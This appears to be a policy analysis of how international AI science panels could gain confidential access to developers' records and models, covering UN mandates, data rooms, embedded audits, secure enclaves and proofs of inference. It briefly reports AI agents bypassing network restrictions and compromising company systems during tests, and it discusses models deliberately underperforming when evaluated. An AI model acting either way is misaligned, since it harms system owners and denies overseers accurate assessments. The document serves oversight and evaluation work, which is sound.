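# Confidential access to AI developers' data and models for international science panels

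## What can international AI science panels see today?

A science panel on artificial intelligence (AI) is an international group of experts who assess the evidence on AI for many governments. The arrangement comes from environmental policy, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has reviewed research for governments since 1988. The two current efforts of this kind on AI are a panel of 40 experts at the United Nations and the International AI Safety Report, which a separate group of researchers writes with the backing of about 30 countries.

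A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they hold much of the evidence that both panels would want, including internal test results, logs of what the models did, and unreleased models. Climate scientists mostly do not face this problem. A panel might obtain some of this evidence through confidential access, which means permission to examine non-public data, documents or models, or to speak with staff, on condition that the experts do not disclose specified details. No science panel has reported having such access.

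Governments have good reason to ask a panel how much AI is speeding up AI research, because faster research leaves them less time to prepare for what comes next. Outsiders can measure how well released models write code, but the companies hold the figures that bear most directly on the question, such as how many experiments their researchers complete with AI help and how quickly their unreleased models are improving.

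### The UN panel's mandate

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI originated in the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in 2024. The UN General Assembly's four-page *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, sets out its powers. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, though Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* disputes that this is enough to earn public trust. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, and they elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, as co-chairs. The panel does not regulate AI. It presents an annual report at a UN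 meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and issues shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need.

In the resolution, the Assembly asked for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The resolution gives the panel no right to request data from companies or from governments that hold company data. It has no procedure for receiving confidential material and no provision for testing models. Panel members may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The Assembly also encourages companies, states and foundations to contribute money and travel support to the panel voluntarily, but it does not ask companies for evidence.

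A developer could brief a working group on unpublished results without breaching the resolution, because "existing research" need not mean published research. However, the panel cannot require a briefing and has no agreed rules for handling the material afterwards. States can revisit the terms in 2027, when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact.

Panel members owe a general duty of secrecy. They have the status of UN "experts on mission", and under the *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002) such experts may not pass on non-public information that they learn through their position, even after they leave it. A developer's lawyer would probably find this too loose. The rule allows disclosure in the normal course of an expert's duties, and a panel member's normal duty is to write a public report. The body that appointed the expert, which for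 this panel is the General Assembly, can authorise other disclosures, and the company that supplied the information would have no say. In its commentary on the rule, the UN acknowledges that it may be difficult to enforce against someone who has left. The only sanction the commentary mentions for that case is a note on the person's file to prevent re-engagement.

The regulations also don't specify where to store a developer's documents or which of the 40 members may read them. The panel's independence might help limit who sees them. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), so no official would need to see secret material to clear a report. However, the panel's work still involves people who are not members, since nine rapporteurs and three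 drafters from UN bodies supported its first report.

### How the panel gathers evidence

Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026, held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and released their *Preliminary Report* at the start of July. Most of the report's 386 references are to sources anyone can look up: academic papers, statistics from research groups, news stories, and documents that developers chose to publish, such as the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The panel has announced a first comprehensive report for 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

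This method was harder to apply to the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in September 2026, because its subject was a single incident inside a company. AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals using software tools with little supervision, had bypassed network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, rests on what the two companies chose to disclose, what the independent evaluator METR reported from its investigation, and wider research.

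Such evidence is poorly suited to settle one objection to the brief. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that the panel had presented a failure of corporate oversight as a problem with the models. Internal records would bear on this directly. Staff messages, for example, might show whether anyone had proposed tighter network controls and why the company did without them, but the panel had no power to ask for such messages.

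The UN's AI panel also has little time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* contrasts the panel's yearly reports with the six to seven years the IPCC spends on an assessment. It also notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. A panel that had to negotiate access with each company separately could easily spend most of a reporting year doing so.

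Some of the panel's work needs little or no confidential evidence. Its second brief, in November 2026, covered how countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models themselves. Public research can support much of the advice in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) on local data, skills and openly available models. The panel mainly needs confidential access for questions about the newest models and the companies that train them.

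### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel and narrower in scope. It grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023, and it covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage those risks. Bengio chairs the report too. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Roughly 100 experts contributed to each.

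A writing team drafts the text from the research literature. An advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations then comments on the drafts, as do outside reviewers. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those who gave feedback, so the writers have some contact with people who know the unpublished evidence. A company reviewer can point out an error or a missing paper, but does not have to explain what the company's own data show, and the writers could not cite a private remark to support a finding.

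The International AI Safety Report has no basis in treaty or statute, so its writers have no more right to a developer's data than any other researchers. They have no procedure for confidential submissions and no testing programme of their own. The report's secretariat is within the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models under agreements with developers, but this does not entitle the writers to the institute's unpublished results.

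The two bodies are not independent checks on each other, because they share a chair and the UN panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for several of its main statements, including the one on missing evidence.

### What the July report says about missing evidence

In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described an "information asymmetry" between companies and society, in which developers can see into the systems they have built but outsiders cannot. The companies also design most of the methods for judging whether those systems are safe. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel concluded that without independent assessment of the kind used for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

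A science panel sees less than those government experts, because it sees only the part of the shared data that somebody later publishes. Selection is as much a problem as scarcity. A developer might publicise a large research speed-up to impress investors, or keep quiet about one that could alarm regulators. A panel that collected the published figures could not tell which motive had shaped them, or how many companies had measured the effect and published nothing.

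Developers' release decisions further limit what panels can see. The panel noted that leading developers have begun to restrict deployment of models that exceed risk thresholds. The companies set those thresholds themselves, and nobody outside verifies them. Outsiders may therefore be unable to run even simple tests on the models that matter most for a question about the pace of research.

The panel's next steps do not include a scheme for confidential access. The panel lists two steps, further thematic briefs and input from the Global Dialogue, and the accompanying text promises consultations with the scientific community. Elsewhere the panel calls for regular dialogue among developers, governments and scientists, and suggests that the UN could host it. Such talks might produce an agreement on access, though the report does not propose one.

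### Three ways to examine a model and its developer

The simplest kind of access is querying a model, which means sending it inputs and recording the outputs, as any customer can. A researcher might give a model a hundred programming tasks and count how many it completes. The panel's July report cites one such study, which measured the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete and found that it doubled every four to seven months. Scores on these tests may be inflated because the answers were in the model's training data. A model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its real ability.

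Inspecting a model's internals means examining its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its activations (the intermediate values it computes as it processes an input). The panel gives the example of a classifier, a small additional program that researchers train on activations to predict whether a model is being honest. Developers of closed models keep the weights private because anyone who copies them can run the model. For these models, the panel notes that independent assessment of such a classifier may be possible only if trusted evaluation organisations get deeper access.

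An examiner can read a developer's records without using the model. These records include training logs, computing budgets, incident reports, staff surveys and data on how customers use the model. For example, an examiner might compare how many experiments each researcher completed before and after the company adopted a new coding model. The panel's report says that developers can supply customer usage data in anonymised, aggregated form, but that no common standard exists for analysing it while protecting privacy.

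Each kind of access helps with a different part of the governments' question. Queries can show whether a released model is able to do research tasks. Access to the model's internals might help show whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or deliberate underperformance. Panels need company records to tell whether research at a company has become faster, and those records need careful reading. For example, a company might complete 200 experiments a month, up from 100 a year earlier, having increased its computing budget by half over the same period. AI assistance might explain much of the increase or very little of it, depending on whether computing power or staff time had been limiting the number of experiments. An examiner would have to see the budgets alongside the output, and would probably want to interview some of the researchers.

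### Trade secrets and hazardous information

Developers have two different grounds for withholding material like this. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The computing budgets in the example would normally qualify, since a rival could infer the company's research priorities from them. Hazardous information is information that could help someone cause serious harm if it became public. A test transcript in which a model gives workable instructions for producing a pathogen is hazardous even if it has no commercial value.

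A developer's consent is enough to decide who may see trade secrets such as its budgets. The loss from a leak would fall mainly on the developer, which can accept that risk in advance, and a court can award damages. Consent should not be enough for a pathogen protocol, because a leak would endanger people who had no part in the arrangement, and compensation afterwards would do little for them.

The choice of reader also depends on what the material contains. For a trade secret, the obvious person to exclude is one with ties to a competitor, however trustworthy otherwise. For hazardous biological details, a competitor's biosecurity specialist might be a suitable reader, while an economist on the panel with no commercial ties would have no reason to receive them. How long the material needs to stay secret also varies. Last year's computing budget loses much of its value once the next generation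 of models is out, whereas instructions for making a pathogen can stay dangerous for decades. Much of the danger from a software flaw passes once users have installed the fix.

Some information is both commercially sensitive and hazardous. If a developer has found a way for AI agents to improve the training of new models, the method is worth a great deal to rivals, and governments that worry about the pace of research may not want it to spread either. A company might also label a test result hazardous because it is embarrassing. A panel would need to ask what harm disclosing each item would cause, and to whom. It might then be able to publish a range for the research speed-up across several companies, but not the budgets and methods behind it. Neither resolution 79/325 nor the UN's regulations for experts on mission distinguish between commercially sensitive and hazardous information. The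 regulations apply the same duty of discretion to all information that has not been made public.

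## Who has proposed confidential access for a panel, and in what form?

Nobody appears to have published a full design for giving an international AI panel confidential access. The closest proposal, from 2024, would have another organisation receive the companies' data and give the panel a cleaned version. A 2025 proposal relies on regular meetings with industry. Other documents mostly recommend better evidence or independent evaluation, without specifying who would have access to which information.

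The idea of such a panel gained ground in 2023, when Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. The IPCC relies on peer-reviewed literature that anyone can read, so its model offers little help with secret data. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, published the same year by Lewis Ho and colleagues, proposed a commission to build expert consensus on AI's opportunities and risks, but put access to models in a separate body, a joint research project on safety. Ho and colleagues expected developers to hesitate, since researchers might copy a model or learn how to rebuild it. In 2024 a UN advisory body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended creating the panel that now exists.

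### An intermediary between companies and scientists

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which followed a workshop run by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and an Oxford research group, recommended two separate reports. The UN would write a broad one with governments over several years. Independent scientists would write an annual one on the most advanced systems, which would have the greater need for company data. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues had in mind data such as the results of model evaluations, deployment statistics and observed impacts.

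Pouget and colleagues suggested that "trusted intermediaries" could collect this material from developers and filter, aggregate and anonymise anything sensitive before publishing it. The scientists would then use the published version. Pouget and colleagues thought safety institutes were well placed to do this, but warned that companies may deal differently with an institute that also has regulatory powers. To encourage accurate reporting, they pointed to legal reporting requirements and safe harbours, which are rules that shield a company from some penalties when it discloses information.

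Under this plan the panel itself would get no confidential access. If it wanted to know how much AI is speeding up AI research, for example, each developer would send its figures to the intermediary, and the panel's scientists might receive an average. They could not ask to see the computing budgets behind one company's figure, or find out whether a company had left out its slowest teams.

Anonymising is also harder with so few companies. If three developers report and the intermediary publishes an average speed-up of 1.5 times, a developer whose own figure is 1.2 can work out that the other two average 1.65. If only two developers take part, each can calculate the other's figure exactly. An intermediary could publish a wide range instead, but governments would learn less.

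Pouget and colleagues say that they do not explore the mechanism in detail. They do not specify who would read the raw data, what contract would cover it or whether the scientists could send questions back. Their evidence that companies would cooperate is one workshop participant's remark, now more than two years old, that industry had shown "meaningful interest".

### Advisers from industry

Morse, Trager and Lall wrote *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) while states were still negotiating the panel's terms. They wanted 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government to lead the work and write the annual report. An industry council of large and small firms would meet these experts at least three times a year and comment on a working draft. Morse et al. reasoned that companies know more about AI's capabilities and risks than anyone else, and might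 share more of what they know if the meetings followed a regular schedule.

They also proposed four working groups, each of which could include up to three specialists with ties to industry or civil society to keep the panel's information up to date. The UK AI Security Institute would be vice-chair of the group on capabilities and risks. This would give the group a member familiar with unpublished test results, but they chose the institute mainly for its experience organising the International AI Safety Report. They did not suggest that it share companies' data.

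The plan does not require companies to bring documents to meetings, and it has no procedure for handling any that they do bring. A developer could tell the experts that their estimate of the research speed-up was too low, but they would have to take its word or ignore it. The industry council could add a footnote to the report only if its members agreed unanimously. A developer with contrary data would therefore need the support of its competitors, and it would presumably not want to show them the data.

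The role that Morse and colleagues gave to governments would also make secret evidence harder to use. A council of 40 member states would approve the annual report and could change its wording by a two-thirds vote. These governments would probably want to see the evidence behind a finding before approving it, so all 40 might read a developer's files. The General Assembly did not adopt this part of the plan, and no state approves the panel's findings today.

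The Assembly did not adopt the limit on industry ties either. Four of the panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. They may know useful things about their own employers, but other developers would have reason to keep trade secrets from them.

### What governments asked for in 2026

Norway and Finland led a joint statement by national leaders in September 2026, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The leaders called for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, with "qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks". They also asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. They did not define "qualified" or "sufficient access", and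 they did not mention the science panel. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

Three days later the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At its close, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted states to develop the framework within a year and to share more information about serious incidents and near misses.

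Guterres's list does not specify whether a safety institute, a private auditor or the panel would carry out such evaluations. The framework would also leave developers free to refuse. Global Issues reported that, before the summit, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described it as neither a treaty nor regulation, but something countries could use to build their own safety systems. A country could still pass a law requiring developers to admit evaluators.

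French President Emmanuel Macron suggested stronger pressure on companies. In a video message to the summit, he argued that accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration signed by 11 AI leaders, should be a condition for market access, according to allAfrica. If governments added providing evidence to the science panel to such conditions, a developer that refused would risk losing customers, but nobody at Bridgetown is reported to have proposed this.

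### Five designs compared

The table lists five ways a panel could obtain or pass on confidential evidence. Only the row on safety institutes follows a proposal written for a panel. The other rows adapt arrangements that auditors, regulators and other inspectors use, so the entries show what a typical version might look like.

| Design | Who sees the evidence | What they see | Where | Legal authority | What the panel may publish |
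|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure data room | Panel members or staff whom the developer admits | Documents, logs and test results that the developer places there | A controlled room or computer system that lets people read but not remove material | A contract between the developer and the panel's host | Notes and statistics that pass a check on the way out |
| Vetted experts | A few people who have passed checks on identity, interests and security | Records, models and staff, within agreed limits | Usually the developer's offices or systems | A nondisclosure agreement, which is a contract limiting what each expert may reveal | Conclusions, after the developer has checked for protected details |
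| Confidential annex | Named recipients, such as certain governments | Detailed findings and some of the evidence | The recipients' own secure storage | The panel's rules and the recipients' promises of secrecy | The main report, without the annex |
| Access through safety institutes | Institute staff; the panel sees what they pass on | Test results and company data, usually in summary | The institute | The institute's agreement with the developer, including consent to pass material on | Filtered, aggregated and anonymised data, as Pouget and colleagues suggest |
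| Legal duty | The people or body that the law names | The categories of information that the law lists | Wherever the law or a regulator decides | A statute or treaty | Whatever the law's secrecy rules allow |

A panel could combine several of these. To study the research speed-up, for example, it might send three vetted experts to read computing budgets in a data room. They could publish a range for the industry and put each company's figures in a confidential annex. If a company refused access, a legal duty would compel it to admit the experts, but somebody would still have to provide the room and decide who could enter it. The annex would let the panel tell governments more than it tells the public, but it would not help the panel obtain evidence, and each added recipient could leak the figures.

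Many of the practical details, such as how long the experts would have, have to come from work on auditing AI companies. Before release, outside evaluators have had access to AI models for anywhere from less than a week to more than 20 working days, and some have had no access until after release. A week might be enough to run standard tests on a model, but probably not to reconstruct how a company's research had changed over a year. Auditors also need to agree in advance on whether they can choose which documents to read and what a company may remove from their report.

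The European Union has written some details of this kind into its rules for the experts who advise its AI regulator. Only the expert leading an inquiry and that expert's contributors may see the information they request, and only for a limited time. The lead expert must first declare what the information is for and explain how they will protect it. The regulator can obtain documents for these experts, but it can also refuse to hand them over. The UN panel has no similar body to obtain documents for it.

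The UN panel might be able to write some of its own rules. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that states could not agree on detailed principles when they set up the panel, and adopted a vague resolution that does not explain how the panel should settle its procedures. The IPCC, by contrast, has an assembly of all its member states to do this. A modest rule on storing and reading confidential submissions might fit within the UN panel's present mandate, but it could not compel a company to submit anything, and it would not remove the General Assembly's power to authorise disclosure by a panel member.

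### Should a panel hold confidential evidence at all?

Some people would prefer an international panel to review public research and leave testing to others. The panel's mandate already suggests this role. Even Pouget and colleagues, who wanted better data from industry, said that the annual scientific report should synthesise existing research rather than conduct new studies.

One reason is that negotiating separately with each developer could take a long time. The panel would also need technical staff to interpret what it received, and Pouget and colleagues doubted that the UN could easily match the UK institute's expertise.

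A panel that depends on companies for access may also become less independent of them. If it expects to ask the same developer for data next year, it has a reason to soften this year's criticism. States disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the panel, but there was wide agreement on protecting it from big technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Secrecy would make that protection harder to check. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) want the panel to publish the evidence it receives, along with meeting summaries and records of its deliberations. The panel could not publish a developer's computing budgets if it had received them in confidence.

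The panel also has to keep the trust of states that distrust one another. Its members come from the United States, China, Russia and many smaller countries. An American developer might agree to show its records to only some members, and governments whose nationals could not see the evidence might then reject the findings. The developer's own government could also intervene. Tucker and colleagues recount that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used export controls, which restrict sending technology abroad, to make Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days. A similar order could presumably cut off the panel's experts in the middle of a study.

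The main reply is that a panel using public evidence also depends on developers. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's claims about what AI can do relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Confidential access would let the panel check some of that evidence against the underlying records. For that to work, the experts would have to choose at least some of what they read, because otherwise the company would still be selecting the evidence, but in private.

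The objection about speed is strongest if the panel wants to run its own tests. Safety institutes and independent evaluators already run such tests, and the panel doesn't have the staff or time to duplicate their work. Reading an existing test report, or the budgets behind a published speed-up, would take much less effort. The panel could also agree standard terms with several developers once and reuse them each year.

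The objection about trust among states is harder to answer. Governments without their own safety institute have to rely on what companies and foreign institutes choose to tell them, so a check by a few panel members from different regions might give them more confidence than they have now. That depends on which members the developers and their governments would admit. If they admitted only citizens of allied countries, other states would have little reason to trust the panel more than a national institute.

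These arguments support using confidential evidence narrowly. The panel could ask for records only when a question matters to many governments and cannot be answered from published work, such as how fast AI research is progressing inside the companies.

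## How can experts examine evidence without taking it away?

Buyers in mergers, experts in patent cases and bank inspectors all read companies' secrets, mostly without keeping copies. A science panel could use their methods to study how much AI is speeding up a developer's research. Newer techniques let a computer analyse confidential data without any outsider seeing it. These methods protect secrets fairly well, but they do not guarantee that the developer has disclosed everything relevant.

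### A review from request to exit

If a developer agreed to let three members of the UN panel examine its research records, each step would have precedents in other fields. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects many of them.

The experts and the company would first agree in writing on the scope of the examination. The European Central Bank also fixes the scope and timetable of its bank inspections in advance. The scope might include two years of experiment counts, computing budgets and staff numbers, plus interviews with ten researchers. It could leave out model weights and training methods, which the experts would not need. The agreement should let the experts ask for more, because they cannot know beforehand which records will matter. They might find, for example, that the company changed its definition of an "experiment" halfway through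 the two years.

On arrival, the experts would hand over their phones and laptops and work on computers that the company manages. Visitors to the US government's most secure intelligence facilities also give up their devices. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room provided by the bank they are inspecting. Their access to its systems is read-only, so nobody can later claim that an inspector altered a figure.

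The company's computers would log every file the experts opened, so the company could cut off access if someone strayed outside the agreed scope. However, the company could also use the log to see what the experts were looking for. If they kept returning to one month's budget, managers could prepare an explanation before anyone asked. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements do too little to protect evaluators' privacy. A neutral custodian could instead hold the log and open it only if somebody suspected a breach.

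The experts would need to take notes, which could reveal company secrets if they left the building. The company's lawyers could review the notes, or a third party could hold them in escrow and release them only on agreed conditions. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much company control over notes could undermine an assessment's independence. Escrow would probably suit a panel better, because the panel might need the notes to defend its finding a year later.

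Somebody would also have to screen whatever left the room. Research centres that hold health records and official statistics check researchers' results before releasing them. The experts might, for example, ask to release one sentence stating that experiments per researcher rose by between 40% and 80% over two years. The reviewer would check whether a competitor could estimate the company's budgets from that range. If the reviewer worked for the company, the experts would need a way to appeal, since the company might block a figure to avoid embarrassment.

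Screening cannot remove what an expert remembers, so a panel would also need personal vetting, contracts and perhaps limits on later jobs.

### Clean rooms, clean teams and source code

Two companies planning a merger are still competitors until the deal closes. They therefore exchange sensitive information only inside clean rooms, a type of secure data room that logs access. They may also appoint a clean team, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes as people who may see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. The team could, for example, compare both companies' prices and tell managers only how much the merger might save.

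A clean team could help a panel study several developers at once. Three members might read the figures from four companies and give the other 37 members a range and a description of their methods. Each developer would then have to trust three people instead of 40. But the other members would be endorsing a finding they could not check.

In American patent cases, the opposing side's experts may need to read a company's source code. They do so on the company's secured computers at its lawyers' offices, where they cannot remove copies and someone logs every inspection. This keeps the experts away from the rest of the business, so they learn less by accident. A room at a law firm would work for budgets and old experiment logs, but not for watching a system in use. In patent cases, a court can also punish a company for hiding code, but the panel has no such backing.

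### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. METR conducted the first one at a leading AI company in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI.

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle:

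- Which systems and practices will the evaluators examine?
- How will they gather information?
- How long will the assessment last?
- When will it take place?
- What terms will govern it?
- What will the evaluators publish?
- Where can they take serious concerns?

They recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. At a minimum, evaluators would examine how the company monitors and restricts its internal AI agents, and whether its models behave as intended.

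They also argue that working on site allows deeper access with tighter security. Remote evaluators often need login credentials that work over the internet, and a thief who stole these from a careless evaluator might gain access to the company's models. On site, the company can show evaluators far more while keeping everything on its own network. The evaluators can also question the person who built a system and follow up quickly on anything odd. If the company built a copy of its systems for remote testing, outsiders would struggle to confirm that the copy was accurate, and it would soon be out of date.

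The security argument for on-site review is strongest when the threat is hacking. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that people on site may overhear conversations or see work unrelated to the review. Companies can reduce this risk by seating evaluators away from other teams. A developer that admitted experts from several rival countries would probably still worry more about what the experts might remember than about stolen passwords.

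Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do comparable work, such as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The company should grant further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell the evaluators the reason. Matching employees' access makes refusals easier to challenge, since a company cannot easily call a record too sensitive to share if an ordinary risk assessor reads it every week. For the research speed-up, the comparable employee would be whoever prepares the company's internal estimate. The standard would not help if nobody had made an estimate, or if only a few executives had seen the data.

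A panel that reports every year could hardly keep people at several companies all the time. A fixed visit would be more realistic, but it might be too short. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but extended the visit to six, and their AI-assisted analysis of the records cost about $400,000 in model usage. A panel would need a similar budget or permission to use the company's own models. Using those models might be awkward if the panel were also investigating them.

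### What each level of access can support

Evaluators who report that they "had access" to a model may mean very different things. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model, information about it, and time to use both. They describe three depths of model access:

- **Black-box:** evaluators can only query the model, though they sometimes also see its written reasoning.
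- **Grey-box:** they also get a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and can train it further on their own data.
- **White-box:** they can see and change its internal computations, and can choose the objective for further training.

Information about the model can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. Combining these scales gives three access levels (AL1 to AL3). At AL1, evaluators have black-box access, mostly minimal information and at least 20 working days. They can offer basic assurance but will probably find only obvious problems. AL2 adds grey-box access and more information, which supports targeted tests of the model's abilities and safeguards. AL3 adds white-box access, comprehensive information and more time, and gives the best chance of detecting a model that hides what it can do. The researchers who proposed these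 levels wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tested closed models with white-box access.

These levels are poorly suited to a panel's question about research speed because the information covers training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safety measures, but not computing budgets or researchers' output.

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The levels cover the company as well as the model. The costs are rough estimates.

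| Level | Typical review | What it can support | What it cannot rule out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of querying one system, with a few internal documents | Standard tests found no dangerous ability in this system | Abilities that are hard to elicit, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to model internals, samples of logs, computing records and staff interviews | The company followed its stated process in the cases examined | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
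| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full model access and authority to examine anything | The company has not hidden a training run above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring or hardware, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks on hardware and staff by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

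An AAL-1 review would let a panel repeat the company's figure for the research speed-up and say where it came from. At AAL-2, the panel could say that the figure matched internal records for the teams it had sampled. It would need something like AAL-3 to say that the company had not left out a large group of experiments. In January, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought the two higher levels might follow in 2027 with enough investment. A panel starting now should therefore plan for AAL-2 at most. That level assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

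### Analysing data that nobody sees

Experts can answer some questions without reading the data. Outsiders analysed a non-public training dataset held by EleutherAI, an AI research group, without receiving it. They used PySyft, a tool from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets people send code to the data and get back only the results. But the organisation that runs the computer can still see both the data and the code.

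A secure enclave is hardware that hides both from the machine's operator. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two organisations can use one to test a secret model with secret questions:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into a chip and publishes certificates, so that anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory.
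3. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it.
4. The developer and the evaluator each compare this fingerprint with the one they expect. This check is called attestation.
5. Both send in their encrypted material, and both approve the code that will run on it.
6. The enclave runs the code and releases only the agreed result, and then the operator shuts it down.

OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as the AI Security Institute was then called. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a very small test. GPT-2, an old and openly available model, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes on a joint call, of which moving the data and computing the result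 took just over one minute. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real test. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure together, but it used no real secrets. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial missed its main goal for this reason.

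In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that went further. The enclave held a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI tests, supplied one set of secret prompts, and Singapore's safety institute supplied another.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this test also had gaps. Outsiders could not inspect all of the code, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is safe only if the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer do not collude against the user. Google was both the cloud operator and the model's owner, so the evaluators still had to trust it to some extent, even though it was not supposed to see their prompts. A panel would do better to use a cloud operator other than the developer and have someone else check the attestation.

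Enclaves do not slow the work down much. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the extra computing time at under 7% for a small Llama model and close to zero for a larger one. It also notes that designers have given up some resistance to physical attack for this speed. This would matter if the enclave sat in a developer's own building. The Gemini test ran on a single graphics processor. The largest models need many connected machines, and secure evaluation on such clusters is still future work.

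A panel could also use an enclave to combine figures from several developers. Each company would load its experiment counts and budgets, and a program they had all approved would release a range for the industry. Nobody, including the panel, would see an individual company's data. The companies would still have to choose an output that did not let them work out one another's figures. The panel also could not tell whether a company had entered false numbers, because attestation confirms only which program ran.

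### Proofs about which model answered

A developer might give evaluators a different model from the one it sells or uses internally. Cryptographers are working on proofs that would expose some of these substitutions. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of model weights. It can then attach to each output a proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

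*Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) proved that outputs came from Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model, modified to use only whole-number arithmetic. The modified model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) differs from the original's about 14% of the time. The proof for a text of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Proofs with this system take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The system is unsuitable for secret models, because anyone who collected about 20,000 proofs could learn the weights.

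Anthropic's FlashProve system hides the weights and has produced proofs for a model with about 400 billion parameters. Solberg points out that each proof checks only one token by default, and that an answer still passes if the developer cuts it short.

Other researchers check random samples of the computation to save time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports proofs that take milliseconds, compared with more than six minutes for an older method that checks the full computation, but they give a weaker guarantee. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) samples the computation that a company actually ran, rather than that of a whole-number copy of the model. But with the default settings, a company could skip almost half of the work on every answer and still pass. Lowering the share it could skip to 10% would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as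 much computation. Researchers have also done early work on proving how a developer trained a model, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports measurements on models of up to 13 billion parameters.

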